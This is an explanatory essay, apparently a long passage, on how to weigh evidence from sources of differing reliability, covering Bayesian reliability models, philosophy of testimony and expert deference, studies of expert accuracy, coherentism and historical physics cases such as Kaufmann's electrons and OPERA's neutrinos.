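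Suppose the prior probability of failure is 0.1, the source has a 0.8 chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source reports failure half the time. The source then reports failure in 180 of 1,000 such cases.

| | Reports of failure when the bracket will fail | Reports of failure when it will hold |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable source (800 cases) | 80 | 0 |
| Unreliable source (200 cases) | 10 | 90 |

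The bracket really will fail in 90 of those 180 cases, so one report raises the probability of failure from 0.1 to 0.5. The source is reliable in 80 of them, so trust in it drops from 0.8 to 0.44. In general, if *h* is the prior for the claim, *r* the chance that the source is reliable and *a* the chance that an unreliable source makes this report, then:

probability of the claim = *h*(*r* + *a*(1 − *r*)) / (*hr* + *a*(1 − *r*))

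trust in the source = *hr* / (*hr* + *a*(1 − *r*))

Trust falls whenever *h* is smaller than *a*. Only 10% of brackets fail, so a reliable source would report failure 10% of the time, while an unreliable one would do so 50% of the time. A report of failure is therefore more typical of an unreliable source. If the source had reported that the bracket would hold, trust would have risen to 0.88.

The calculation that lowers trust in the source also raises the probability of the claim. A system that cut its trust to 0.44 but left the probability of failure at 0.1 would be breaking the rule by protecting its existing belief from the report.

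Bovens and Hartmann's full model adds a step between the claim and the report. An instrument often reports on a test consequence, which is something more likely to be true if the claim is true. In the workshop, the claim is that the bracket on the wall will fail, the consequence is that a sample breaks in the laboratory, and the report is the log that the planning system reads. Suppose the good load test keeps its rates of 0.95 and 0.02, but the log has only a 0.8 chance of being reliable and is otherwise random. The likelihood ratio then drops from 47.5 to 7.4, which removes most of the test's advantage over the engineer, whose ratio is 5.3.

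The model is deliberately crude, since real sources are neither perfect nor random. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, defend the two extremes as a minimal picture for someone who knows almost nothing about how a source arrives at its reports. The model also assumes that a source's reliability is independent of whether the claim is true. This assumption is usually harmless, but it fails for the data sheet. If the factory has switched to a weaker alloy, the bracket is more likely to fail and the sheet is more likely to be wrong.

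### What simulations of rival models found

A second model, by the philosopher Erik Olsson, allows for sources that are worse than random. A source that is always wrong is useful once people know that it is, because they can believe the opposite of whatever it reports. The model assigns a probability to every degree of reliability, from always right to always wrong, and updates these probabilities after each report. Merdes and colleagues compared it with a version of Bovens and Hartmann's model that updates after each report and then discards the report.

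Each simulated agent received ten reports from one source about one claim, and never learned the right answer. The researchers varied both the source's true reliability and how often the claim was true from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and ran every combination 1,000 times. They included an agent whose trust in the source was fixed at 0.66, and an ideal agent that knew the source's true reliability. They scored each agent by the squared difference between its final belief and the truth.

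When the agents began with no idea whether the claim was true, the two that revised their trust did hardly better than the one that didn't. None of the three coped with sources that were usually wrong, even though Olsson's model can represent them. A short calculation shows why. Suppose an Olsson agent gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and starts with an average trust of 0.67. A consistent liar asserts the claim, which is false. The agent's belief rises to 0.67, but its trust stays the same because it had no expectation either way. When the liar repeats the claim, the report agrees with what the agent now believes, so its trust rises to 0.70 and its belief to 0.80, even though the belief came from the liar in the first place.

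Merdes and colleagues then told the agents the base rate, which is how often the claim was true across the simulated cases. This helped the Olsson agent recognise unreliable sources, at least when the claim was nearly always true or nearly always false. When sources were usually wrong, the Olsson agent did better than the other agents but still made large errors. With very reliable sources and extreme base rates, it did worse than the agent with fixed trust, because it relied so heavily on what it expected that it almost ignored the reports.

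The agents' results also depended on the order of the reports. In the earlier case, one report of failure left the system with a probability of failure of 0.5 and a trust of 0.44. Those two numbers don't record how failure depends on the source's reliability. If the source is reliable, the bracket will certainly fail, and if it is unreliable, the probability of failure is still 0.1. If the same source then reports that the bracket will hold, the source must be random, because a fully reliable source can't make both reports. The probability of failure should therefore return to 0.1. A system that kept only the two numbers gets 0.28 instead, or 0.16 if the reports arrive in the opposite order.

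A system can avoid this by storing every report and recalculating from the beginning each time. Merdes and colleagues object that the revised trust then has no effect, because the belief about the claim still depends on the trust the system started with. That criticism is fair when all the reports concern one unsettled claim, but weaker when a source reports on many questions and some are later settled. People judge a pregnancy test by the record of which women turned out to be pregnant, not by whether it agrees with their hunches. The simulations are good evidence against revising trust mainly by agreement with one's own beliefs, but not against revising it by results, because the simulated agents never saw any.

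### How people judge a claim and its source together

People revise their trust in a source according to whether its claims agree with what they already believe, even when they know almost nothing about the source. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, ran five experiments with short written scenarios. In one, a man called Michael recommended either drinking plenty of fluids or taking valium for a severe cough. Some participants read that Michael was a clinical nurse specialist and others that he was a drug addict.

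In the first experiment, 99 people rated how convincing a claim was from 0 to 10, then learned who had made it and rated it again. Reliable sources raised the rating by an estimated 1.84 points and unreliable sources lowered it by 0.72. In the second, 131 people rated the source before and after reading his claim. An expected claim raised the source's rating by 0.45 points, and an unexpected one lowered it by 1.12.

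The team repeated both experiments with 79 new participants in each, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online jobs. Three of the four effects appeared again. The exception was the effect of unexpected claims on the source's rating, which was estimated at −0.20. Its plausible range ran from −0.64 to 0.22, so the data were compatible with either a drop in trust or no change.

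In the last experiment, 416 people rated a claim that was neither likely nor unlikely, without being asked about reliability. Some of them had first read another claim from the same source. Those who had first read an expected claim gave ratings 0.64 points higher than those who had first read an unexpected one. Comparisons with the group that read only one claim were inconclusive, so it isn't clear whether the expected claims built trust, the unexpected ones damaged it, or both.

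Collins and colleagues found that people rated claims lower after learning that they came from an unreliable source, and took this as a sign that people treat some sources as worse than random, as Olsson's model allows. But people first rated each claim with no source named, and may have assumed that it came from somebody ordinary. Learning that it came from a drug addict would then take away support they had already counted. The unreliable sources were also a mixed group. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in an earlier conference paper with the same title, list among them an oven salesperson on commission, who has a motive to mislead, and a five-year-old with a toy weather station, who is more likely to be just guessing.

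The effect of content on trust matters more for anyone who has to settle a conflict. Participants didn't know that the unexpected claims were false. In the first experiment, they rated these claims about 3 out of 10 on average before learning the source. Some loss of trust in such cases is consistent with Bayes' rule. But if two groups start with opposite beliefs, each will lose trust in the other's sources and give less weight to later evidence from them. Collins and colleagues suggest that this contributes to political polarisation, though their experiments didn't test it.

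### Questions with many possible answers

A bracket either fails or holds, so a report about it can be wrong in only one way. Many questions have more than two possible answers, and for those a source's error rate doesn't fully determine the weight of its report.

Suppose a digit stamped on the bracket identifies its steel, and a camera reads the digit correctly 80% of the time, whatever the digit is. The camera reads a 3. If the digit is a 3, the probability of that reading is 0.8. If it is an 8, the probability is 0.2, the chance that the camera misreads the digit, multiplied by the chance that a misread 8 is read as a 3. The likelihood ratio for 3 against 8 is 0.8 divided by that product.

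Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give the general formula, which they use as a standard for judging how language models respond to evidence. If *r* is the source's reliability and *e* is the probability that its error, when it makes one, takes this particular form, the report changes the log odds by:

log (*r* / (1 − *r*)) − log *e*

The first term depends only on how often the source is right. The second is larger when the mistake would be unusual for this source. For example, if worn stamps often make an 8 look like a 3 but almost never make a 1 look like a 3, the second term is larger for mistaking a 1 for a 3 than for mistaking an 8 for a 3.

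| If the true digit is not 3 | Share of the camera's errors that produce a 3 | Likelihood ratio for 3 | Doublings of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is an 8 | 0.90 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Every wrong digit is equally likely | 0.11 | 36 | 5.2 |
| It is a 1 | 0.01 | 400 | 8.6 |

The camera's reading is strong evidence that the digit isn't a 1 and weak evidence that it isn't an 8. A single reliability score would give the reading the same weight in both cases, which is correct only if the source spreads its errors evenly over the wrong answers. With two possible answers, only one mistake is possible, so *e* is 1, the second term disappears, and the formula reduces to the ordinary ratio for a source that is equally reliable whichever answer is true.

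Error patterns also help in choosing a second source. Another camera of the same model would probably misread the same worn 8, even if both cameras are very accurate overall. Someone who reads the stamp by touch may make more mistakes in total, but they are a better check on this reading if those mistakes rarely turn an 8 into a 3.

Kawada and Kellis also show that a report's value depends on who receives it. Suppose a beginner answers 30% of a set of questions correctly alone, 90% after seeing a correct suggestion and 10% after seeing a wrong one. With suggestions that are right 70% of the time, the beginner's score rises to 66%. An expert scores 90% alone, 98% after a correct suggestion and 50% after a wrong one. The same suggestions lower the expert's score to about 84%. An ideal reasoner would never do worse on average after hearing a report, since it could give the report little weight.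 But people and systems that respond to a source in a fixed way can do worse, so a rule that considers only the source can't be best for both the beginner and the expert.

### When nobody knows the error rates

Critics can object that this arithmetic depends on error rates that few people have. Few workshops have broken enough brackets to know that a test wrongly fails 2% of the good ones, and most engineers have never had their predictions scored.

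A rough range for the likelihood ratio is often enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even when hypotheses give only vague probabilities for the evidence, it may be possible to bound the ratio from above and below. Suppose the system's only data on the good load test is that it catches 90% to 99% of bad brackets and wrongly fails 1% to 5% of good ones. The ratio is then between 18 and 99. With the data sheet and the consistency check included, the probability of failure is between 0.54 and 0.87, so failure is more likely than not throughout the range. If the engineer's ratio is between 2.8 and 18, the probability after her report is between 0.16 and 0.54, and that range doesn't show which outcome is more likely.

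The system may not need better estimates to decide. If a falling motor would cost ten times as much as waiting for a stronger bracket, the system should wait whenever the probability of failure is above 0.1. Every figure in both ranges is above 0.1, so it should wait whichever figure is right.

Ranges also show which rate is worth measuring more precisely. If the test caught 99% of bad brackets instead of 95%, its ratio would rise only from 47.5 to 49.5, but if it wrongly failed 5% of good brackets instead of 2%, the ratio would drop to 19. When a source's reports of failure seem very strong, the system should check most carefully how often that source gives false alarms.

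A fixed ranking of sources also makes assumptions about their error rates, which are easier to dispute when stated as numbers. The army captains in Samet's study gave estimates for a "completely reliable" source that correspond to likelihood ratios from 1.9 to 99 on a yes-or-no question with even prior odds.

The objection does hold for a source with no record on questions whose answers are known. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither of the models they tested can accurately estimate reliability from the reports alone. Without a record, a reliability figure like 0.8 is a guess, and the posterior is no better than the guess. The system can try several guesses to see whether the answer changes. If it does, the system needs to score the source against known answers or find another source.

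### When a fixed order is a good shortcut

A fixed ranking of sources gives nearly the same answers as Bayes' rule when the top source outweighs all the others combined. The good load test comes close to being that strong. After it fails a bracket, one engineer's approval lowers the probability of failure from 0.84 to 0.55, so the bracket is still more likely to fail than not. Approval from a second engineer who judges independently lowers it to 0.23. The rule that the load test always wins is therefore safe only in a workshop with one engineer.

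The shortcut is safer when the lower sources mostly copy each other, because their agreement then adds little evidence. It also makes sense when decisions are frequent and mistakes are easy to undo, because estimating rates for every source could take more effort than the extra accuracy is worth. And it can protect against bias, because someone who wants a particular answer can adjust a dozen estimated rates until the calculation produces it, but can't easily alter an order that others agreed in advance.

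The ranking of sources should still depend on the question. It also needs an exception for a top-ranked source that has stopped working, as the 737 MAX crashes showed.

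## The view that non-experts should defer to experts

The case for deferring to experts starts with people who have no training in a field. Few patients, for example, know how often their doctor is wrong, and few could follow the reasoning behind a diagnosis if the doctor explained it. How far such people should defer depends partly on why anyone should believe what another person says.

### Whether trust needs a reason

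The philosopher David Hume held in *Of Miracles* (1748) that we believe witnesses only because experience has taught us that what people report usually matches the facts. Trust should therefore vary with the witness. Hume would lower it when witnesses contradict each other, gain from being believed, or speak with hesitation or too much force.

When a report contradicts a belief, Hume weighs our experience of witnesses against our experience of the world, and accepts the stronger side only to the degree that it outweighs the weaker. A miracle goes against everything we have seen of nature, so we should believe in one only if it would be even more miraculous for the witness to be lying or mistaken. This rule can lead a careful person to reject a true report. In one of Hume's examples, an Indian prince who had never seen frost refused to believe the first accounts of its effects, and Hume thought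 the prince reasoned correctly.

Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid thought trust needed no such support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Reid held that people naturally tend to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to sense when a speaker is untrustworthy. On this view, we may believe a speaker unless we have a reason not to, just as we believe our eyes. C. A. J. Coady argued in 1992 that nobody could collect the evidence Hume asks for, because checking what one person says often means asking another, whose word would also need checking. According to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, Coady concluded that testimony is a source of knowledge largely on a par with perception and memory.

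Some of Hume's successors reply that we need evidence only about this speaker on this occasion. If a friend has told us about new pets before and we always found them there when we visited, we have good reason to believe him about his latest puppy. But a traveller seems entitled to believe a stranger's directions without that history, and a three-year-old can't check whether her parents are reliable. Reid's position has the opposite problem. It lets us believe an anonymous blogger just because we know nothing against him.

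The two positions differ less once there is a contradiction. A well-supported belief that conflicts with a report is a reason to doubt the report, so Reid's default is no longer enough to justify trusting it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) points out in *Experts* that the default also can't resolve a contradiction between two speakers, because it favours both. In his example, a man resting in his car with his eyes closed hears someone describe the passing traffic. He then opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Whatever trust the man owed the speaker at first, he should now judge the report by this new evidence about the speaker.

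### Replacing one's own reasons

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, argued that an authority's directive replaces a person's own reasons rather than being added to them. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief in 2012. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) explains it with Zagzebski's example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. He knows that he is late and that a ticket would be expensive, but he doesn't weigh these reasons. On Zagzebski's view, a patient should likewise accept a doctor's diagnosis without weighing his own opinion, though he still has one.

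Raz mainly argues that a novice who mixes in his own view does worse than one who defers. Suppose an engineer judges 90 of every 100 brackets correctly and an apprentice judges 70 correctly, and their errors are independent. They disagree about 34 brackets, and the engineer is right about 27 of those.

| What the apprentice does when they disagree | Correct judgements out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Keeps his own view | 70 |
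| Keeps his own view in a third of cases, picked without knowing who is right | 83 |
| Always adopts the engineer's view | 90 |

Zagzebski supports the argument with experiments in which subjects had to predict whether a red or a green light would flash. If green flashes 75% of the time, rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green on only 75% of trials, which makes them right about 62.5% of the time.

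Lackey replies that these results favour following the expert every time, which doesn't require the apprentice to discard his own opinion. He would still get 90 right if he weighed both opinions and always found the engineer's stronger. He would also notice when they disagree, which he would miss if he ignored his own view. In those cases she is right 27 times out of 34, so he should be about 79% confident in her answer instead of 90%.

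That calculation assumes that the apprentice's opinion contains independent information. Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, argue that it typically doesn't, because the expert has probably evaluated the same evidence better. If the engineer has already seen the scratch that worries the apprentice and judged it harmless, the apprentice would be wrong to count it against her verdict. But if he saw someone drop the bracket last week and she doesn't know, his evidence still matters, and he should tell her before deciding whether to defer.

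### How a novice could notice a gross error

Lackey's most serious objection is that replacement would leave a novice unable to recognise an expert's gross errors. She imagines someone who regards her pastor as an authority on morals and hears him say that women are morally inferior to men. Everything else this person knows about women and men shows that the claim is absurd, but she is supposed to set that evidence aside. If she later loses faith in the pastor, she may have little evidence of her own to rely on, because she had no reason to gather any.

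Zagzebski considers a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life. She argues that the patient is more certain that nobody should take so many pills than that the doctor is an authority, so the doctor loses her authority. Lackey objects that comparing these two beliefs is a form of weighing, which replacement was meant to rule out. She adds that many people keep trusting leaders who make outrageous claims, especially in closed groups whose members all learned their standards from the same leader.

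Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority* (2021), also rejects Zagzebski's answer but defends a narrower form of replacement, in which an expert's judgement sets aside only the novice's reasons that belong to the expert's field. The patient can still use the rest of what he knows. For example, he doesn't need medical training to see that nobody could swallow 4,000 pills an hour, which is more than one a second.

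Grundmann accepts that a novice who reasons this way will miss some gross errors. He considers this tolerable because true statements can also seem absurd to people without training. For example, if someone added 12 metres to a rope that fits tightly around the equator and raised it evenly, the gap between the rope and the ground would be 1.9 metres, though most people would expect almost none. The radius of a circle grows by the added length divided by 2π, whatever the circle's size.

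The dispute therefore depends partly on how often a judgement that seems absurd to a novice is wrong. On a yes-or-no question, overruling the expert gains a correct answer when she is wrong and loses one when she is right, so overruling judgements that seem absurd improves the novice's record only if more than half of them are wrong. Lackey suggests that a novice could follow the expert except when he *knows* she is wrong. That would help, but the people who misjudge the rope may also feel that they know. It is usually safer to ask the expert to repeat or explain a judgement that seems absurd, or to ask another expert, before overruling anyone.

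This is less helpful if the expert is dishonest, because she can choose falsehoods that only another expert would recognise. *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* makes this kind of objection to both the original view and its modified versions.

Lackey proposes treating experts as advisers instead, as a jury should when it hears expert witnesses for both sides. An adviser must be able to answer questions. Lackey describes a cancer doctor who relies only on a competent colleague's word when she tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. Her statement is true, but she hasn't seen the scans or heard the colleague's reasons, so she couldn't answer the patient's questions about it. An agent that repeats a 600 kg rating without knowing how the manufacturer measured it has the same weakness.

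### Choosing between experts who disagree

Neither replacement nor weighing tells a novice which of two opposed experts to believe. Goldman examines five kinds of evidence that might.

| Evidence | What the novice looks for | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Whether one expert answers the other's points | Weakly, because the novice can't check the technical claims |
| Agreement | How many other experts take each side | Only as far as those experts judged for themselves |
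| Credentials and ratings | What other experts think of each one's competence | As well as the people who awarded them |
| Interests | Whether either expert gains from a particular answer | Well, if only one of them does |
| Past record | How often each expert has been right | Best, if the novice can find it |

Goldman thinks a debate can help even a listener who can't follow the science judge which expert knows more. An expert who answers every objection may well know more than a rival who doesn't. But a well-coached witness can sound fluent without being right. This also counts against Lackey's suggestion that novices can identify good advisers partly by how clearly they explain things and how attentively they listen. Those qualities make advice easier to use, but a mistaken expert can have them too.

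Counting experts can mislead if some of them merely copy others, as a guru's followers do. Goldman concludes that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of each other.

Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap may not be due to bias, since companies may prefer to fund studies of drugs they expect to do well. Even so, a reader who knows only that a drug company paid for a study should expect a favourable conclusion and give it less weight.

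Goldman argues that a novice can sometimes check an expert's past record, even if he couldn't judge the answers when they were given, because a question only experts can answer today may be one that anyone can answer later. Few people in 2000 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there that day will know. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner can see whether the repair worked. Repeated success is unlikely to be luck when there are many possible answers.

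Once novices have verified a few experts in this way, they have some reason to trust the people those experts train or recommend. The value of credentials and agreement thus depends partly on some expert's track record. Goldman admits that novices often can't check that record. A juror, for instance, can't leave the courtroom to investigate a witness. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, goes further, arguing that the public isn't equipped to settle disagreements between experts.

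A simulation suggests that groups can find their better-informed members without anyone keeping explicit records. In *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, Douven and Kriegeskorte (2026) used 376 Americans' estimates of how probable each of 1,200 general-knowledge claims was, half of which were true. They modeled each person as an agent with an urn that started with one ticket for every agent. In each round, an agent picked a claim at random, drew a ticket, and compared its own answer with that of the agent on the ticket. After learning whether the claim was true, it added a ticket for whichever agent had come closer.

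After 1,000 rounds of a typical run, the correlation between how often an agent was consulted and how many of the 1,200 claims it had judged correctly was about 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. When all the agents drew from a shared pool of tickets, the better agents stood out sooner. But the agents learned the right answer in every round, which rarely happens to people choosing between doctors. The reported benefit to the agents is also weak evidence, because the simulation revealed the truth and then credited each agent with the better of the two answers, so an agent could never score worse than it would have alone.

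### When expert judgement is accurate

Deference makes sense only if experts are more often right than the people deferring to them. Mizrahi claims in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that, under uncertainty, experts' judgements are not significantly more likely to be true than a novice's, or even than chance. He adds that experts have much the same biases as everyone else. Studies of expert accuracy support him in some fields but not others.

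In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Klein had studied fire commanders whose quick judgements were often good, while Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement. They agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for some signs to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

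An engineer who rejects nearly every bracket she inspects fails the second condition. Nobody uses the brackets she rejects, so she never learns which of them would have held, and thirty years in the job may not have improved her judgement much.

Even where the environment is fairly regular, a simple formula often predicts at least as well as an expert. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies comparing the two on questions about health and behaviour, such as a patient's diagnosis or whether a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. A 2006 meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, limited to mental health practitioners, found statistical methods 13%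 more accurate in its most rigorous set of studies.

One reason is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, while a person may weigh them differently from one day to the next. But somebody has to decide which facts go into the formula. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that even crude formulas, which gave every factor equal weight, tended to outperform expert judges. This suggests that experts are better at knowing what to look for than at combining what they find. They can also notice an exception that the formula leaves out. In Paul Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg.

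Political forecasting meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions poorly, since events seldom repeat and outcomes may take years to arrive. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 professional commentators and advisers on politics and economics. On average, these experts did little or no better than giving every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. The experts were hardly more accurate within their own specialism than outside it. Some people did forecast well year after year in later tournaments, which used shorter-range questions and scored the answers regularly.

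Asking experts to predict an experiment's result gives the closest comparison between expert judgment and direct tests. For *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope paid online workers to press two keys alternately under various incentives, and asked 208 academic experts to forecast how much effort each of 15 incentives would produce. The experts' average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Experts came closer to the actual figures than non-experts did, but were no better at ranking the incentives by effectiveness. Neither academic rank nor number of citations predicted which experts would do well.

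Experts did worse in a larger experiment in a more natural setting. *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, 2021) tested 54 four-week programmes for encouraging exercise on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits. Outside judges, including professors and practitioners, couldn't predict which would work best.

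Mizrahi's claim is therefore too general. It fits long-range political forecasts and the gym programmes, but not the fire commanders. The experts in DellaVigna and Pope's study didn't rank the effects better than non-experts, but they did know more about the size of the effects. A title or a long career is weak evidence of accuracy unless the work has given the expert regular chances to discover her mistakes. If nobody knows whether it has, someone can test her on questions with known answers.

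### Why experts and tests are often not rivals

The gym study gives some support to putting direct tests first, since only the experiment could identify the best programmes. But direct tests still need competent people to design them. In the gym study, researchers had to devise the 54 programmes, decide to count visits and choose how long to run the trial. Competent people also had to decide what to count in CAST, the heart-rhythm trial, and somebody has to decide where to hang the weights in a load test.

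Experts depend on tests just as much, because they learn from the results and novices need the same results to check their records.

The two do conflict when the engineer has predicted that a bracket will hold and a sound test then breaks it. If she has nothing to add to her prediction, the test should normally count for more, because it measured what she was trying to predict. Her disagreement deserves more weight if it concerns the test itself. For example, if she says that the sample came from a different batch, she gives the planning system a reason to think the result may be misleading, and the system can check the batch number before deciding whether to rely on it.

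## The view that a belief must fit the rest of what is known

Coherentists are philosophers who hold that beliefs get their support from one another. They think we should judge every report by how well it fits the rest of our beliefs. An engineer judges a test this way when other things she knows make her suspect that a broken sample came from the wrong batch.

To fit together, beliefs must support each other as well as avoid contradiction. Laurence BonJour, who defended the view in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), compares two sets of beliefs. In one, all ravens are black, this bird is a raven, and this bird is black. In the other, this chair is brown, electrons are negatively charged, and today is Thursday. Both sets are consistent, but only the beliefs about ravens support each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic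 Justification*, BonJour counts a consistent set as more coherent when more inferences connect its members, when it doesn't split into unrelated parts, and when it leaves fewer anomalies unexplained. He gives no rule for combining these criteria into one score.

### Why beliefs might support one another

The planning system believes the bracket will hold 500 kg because the steel is strong, and it believes the steel is strong because of the data sheet. Someone can then ask why it believes the data sheet, and can question each further answer in the same way. Arguing in a circle doesn't help, because a belief in doubt can't support itself. BonJour's solution was that coherence justifies a whole system of beliefs, and that a single belief is justified by its place in that system rather than by a chain of reasons.

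The usual objection is that two novels can each be coherent and still contradict each other, so coherence alone cannot show which beliefs are true. BonJour and most other coherentists therefore give a special role to beliefs close to experience, such as the belief that a bracket has snapped, formed by looking at it. This concedes something to people who put direct tests first. BonJour gradually moved away from his 1985 position.

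W. V. O. Quine compared our beliefs to a web that touches experience only at its edges. If we walk down Elm Street and don't see the brick houses we expected, we can give up the belief about the houses, decide that we are on another street, or even decide that we are hallucinating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that Quine thought people usually change as few beliefs as possible, and the least central ones first. This is why a technician with a strange reading checks her scale before she doubts arithmetic. But Quine described this as a psychological tendency with practical advantages, and that doesn't prove that the smallest change is most likely to be right.

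### A test never faces one belief alone

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment can't test a hypothesis in isolation. To predict that a sample will hold 500 kg on the laboratory's rig, the planning system has to rely on its belief about the bracket and also assume that the scale works, that the sample is made of the same steel, and that the technician hung the weights in the right place. If the sample breaks at 430 kg, at least one of these beliefs is false, but the result alone doesn't show which.

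In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling proposed using Bayes' rule to work out how much an unexpected result should lower confidence in each of the beliefs it conflicts with. Suppose there are only two such beliefs, the claim about the bracket and the assumption that the scale works, and that the truth of one doesn't affect the probability of the other. Suppose also that a reading of 430 kg is impossible if both are true and equally likely in every other case.

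| Probability beforehand that the claim is true | Probability beforehand that the scale works | Probability afterwards that the claim is false | Probability afterwards that the scale is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The last two figures in a table row can add up to more than 1 because both beliefs may be false at once. The belief that had less support beforehand is more likely to be false. If the technician checked the scale that morning, the system should give up its claim, but if hundreds of earlier tests support the claim, it should suspect the scale.

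Astronomers have guessed both rightly and wrongly about which belief to give up when an observation doesn't fit. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, and astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan. Vulcan didn't exist, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained the difference.

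Both proposals saved Newton's theory, so astronomers couldn't choose between them by how well they fit existing beliefs. But each predicted a planet that astronomers could look for. Someone who blames the scale for a bad result should likewise be able to name a check that would reveal the fault.

### How to recognise a good instrument

The sociologist Harry Collins argued that such checks can be circular, a problem he called the experimenters' regress. Scientists accept a result as correct if it comes from a good instrument, but they recognise a good instrument by its correct results. When nobody knows the correct result, he claimed, no formal test can settle whether the instrument works, so scientists negotiate, and their careers and other interests influence the outcome.

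His main example was the search for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Joseph Weber reported around 1970 that he had detected them, but six other experiments found nothing. The physicist Allan Franklin replied that the critics had good reasons for rejecting Weber's result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) recounts that the critics fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and picked them up, while Weber's method of analysis failed to find such pulses. They also tried Weber's preferred method on their own data and still found no waves. Weber admitted to a programming error that had created false matches between his two detectors, and he had reported matches in data that turned out to have been recorded four hours apart.

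Collins could answer that an artificial pulse may not resemble a real gravitational wave. This is a fair worry about an instrument built to find something nobody has seen, but Franklin argues in *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the case isn't typical. A physicist can test a new spectrometer, which separates light into its colours, by pointing it at hydrogen and looking for the pattern of lines already known. Later work also supports Weber's critics, since the waves that detectors first recorded in 2015 were far too weak for his apparatus to detect.

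When an apparatus fails a check on a known effect, adjusting it until it gives the expected result can hide a real discovery if the expectation is wrong. In a search for particles with a third or two thirds of an electron's charge, Giacomo Morpurgo first measured charges of every size, then adjusted the apparatus until it gave only whole multiples of the electron's charge. Franklin considers this a proper repair because earlier experiments had strongly supported whole multiples. A team can reduce the risk by making its adjustments on known cases and keeping them fixed when it measures the unknown one.

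### Kaufmann's electrons

In the early 1900s the German physicist Walter Kaufmann sent fast electrons from radium through electric and magnetic fields and measured how far their paths bent. Physicists expected faster electrons to be harder to deflect but disagreed about how much harder. According to Max Abraham's theory, an electron at nine tenths of the speed of light should resist deflection about 1.8 times as strongly as a slow one. Hendrik Lorentz's and Albert Einstein's theories differed from each other, but both gave a figure of about 2.3. In 1906 Kaufmann reported that his results were incompatible with their formula.

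Lorentz wrote to a colleague that he would have to give up his hypothesis. Einstein acknowledged in 1907 that rival theories fit the measurements better, but he thought them improbable because their explanation of the electron's mass was not part of a theory that covered a wider range of phenomena. This was an argument from coherence, and it did not identify Kaufmann's error. Max Planck looked for the error in the experiment itself. He reworked the data and later suggested that leftover gas in the apparatus might have weakened the electric field.

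Alfred Bucherer's measurements in 1908 agreed with Lorentz and Einstein, and many physicists took the matter as settled before it quite was. In 1938 Charles Zahn and Arthur Spees argued that Bucherer's type of apparatus couldn't separate the theories as well as people had assumed. More accurate measurements in 1940 did rule out Abraham's theory. Physicists had been right to resist Kaufmann's result, but they seem to have checked Bucherer's less carefully, perhaps because it was the result they wanted.

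### OPERA's neutrinos

In September 2011 physicists announced that they had measured neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, travelling faster than light. The neutrinos travelled 730 km underground from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to the OPERA detector at Gran Sasso in Italy. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS*, reported that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 billionths of a second earlier than light would have, a lead of about 18 metres. The team gave the result a significance of 6.0 sigma, meaning that errors of the size they had allowed for would produce a gap this large about once in a billion tries.

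Many physicists still expected to find a mistake. Relativity had passed a century of tests, and neutrinos detected in 1987 also counted against the result. They came from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away and reached the Earth within hours of its light. At OPERA's excess speed, they would have arrived about four years before the light. The two results didn't directly contradict each other, because the 1987 neutrinos had roughly a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's.

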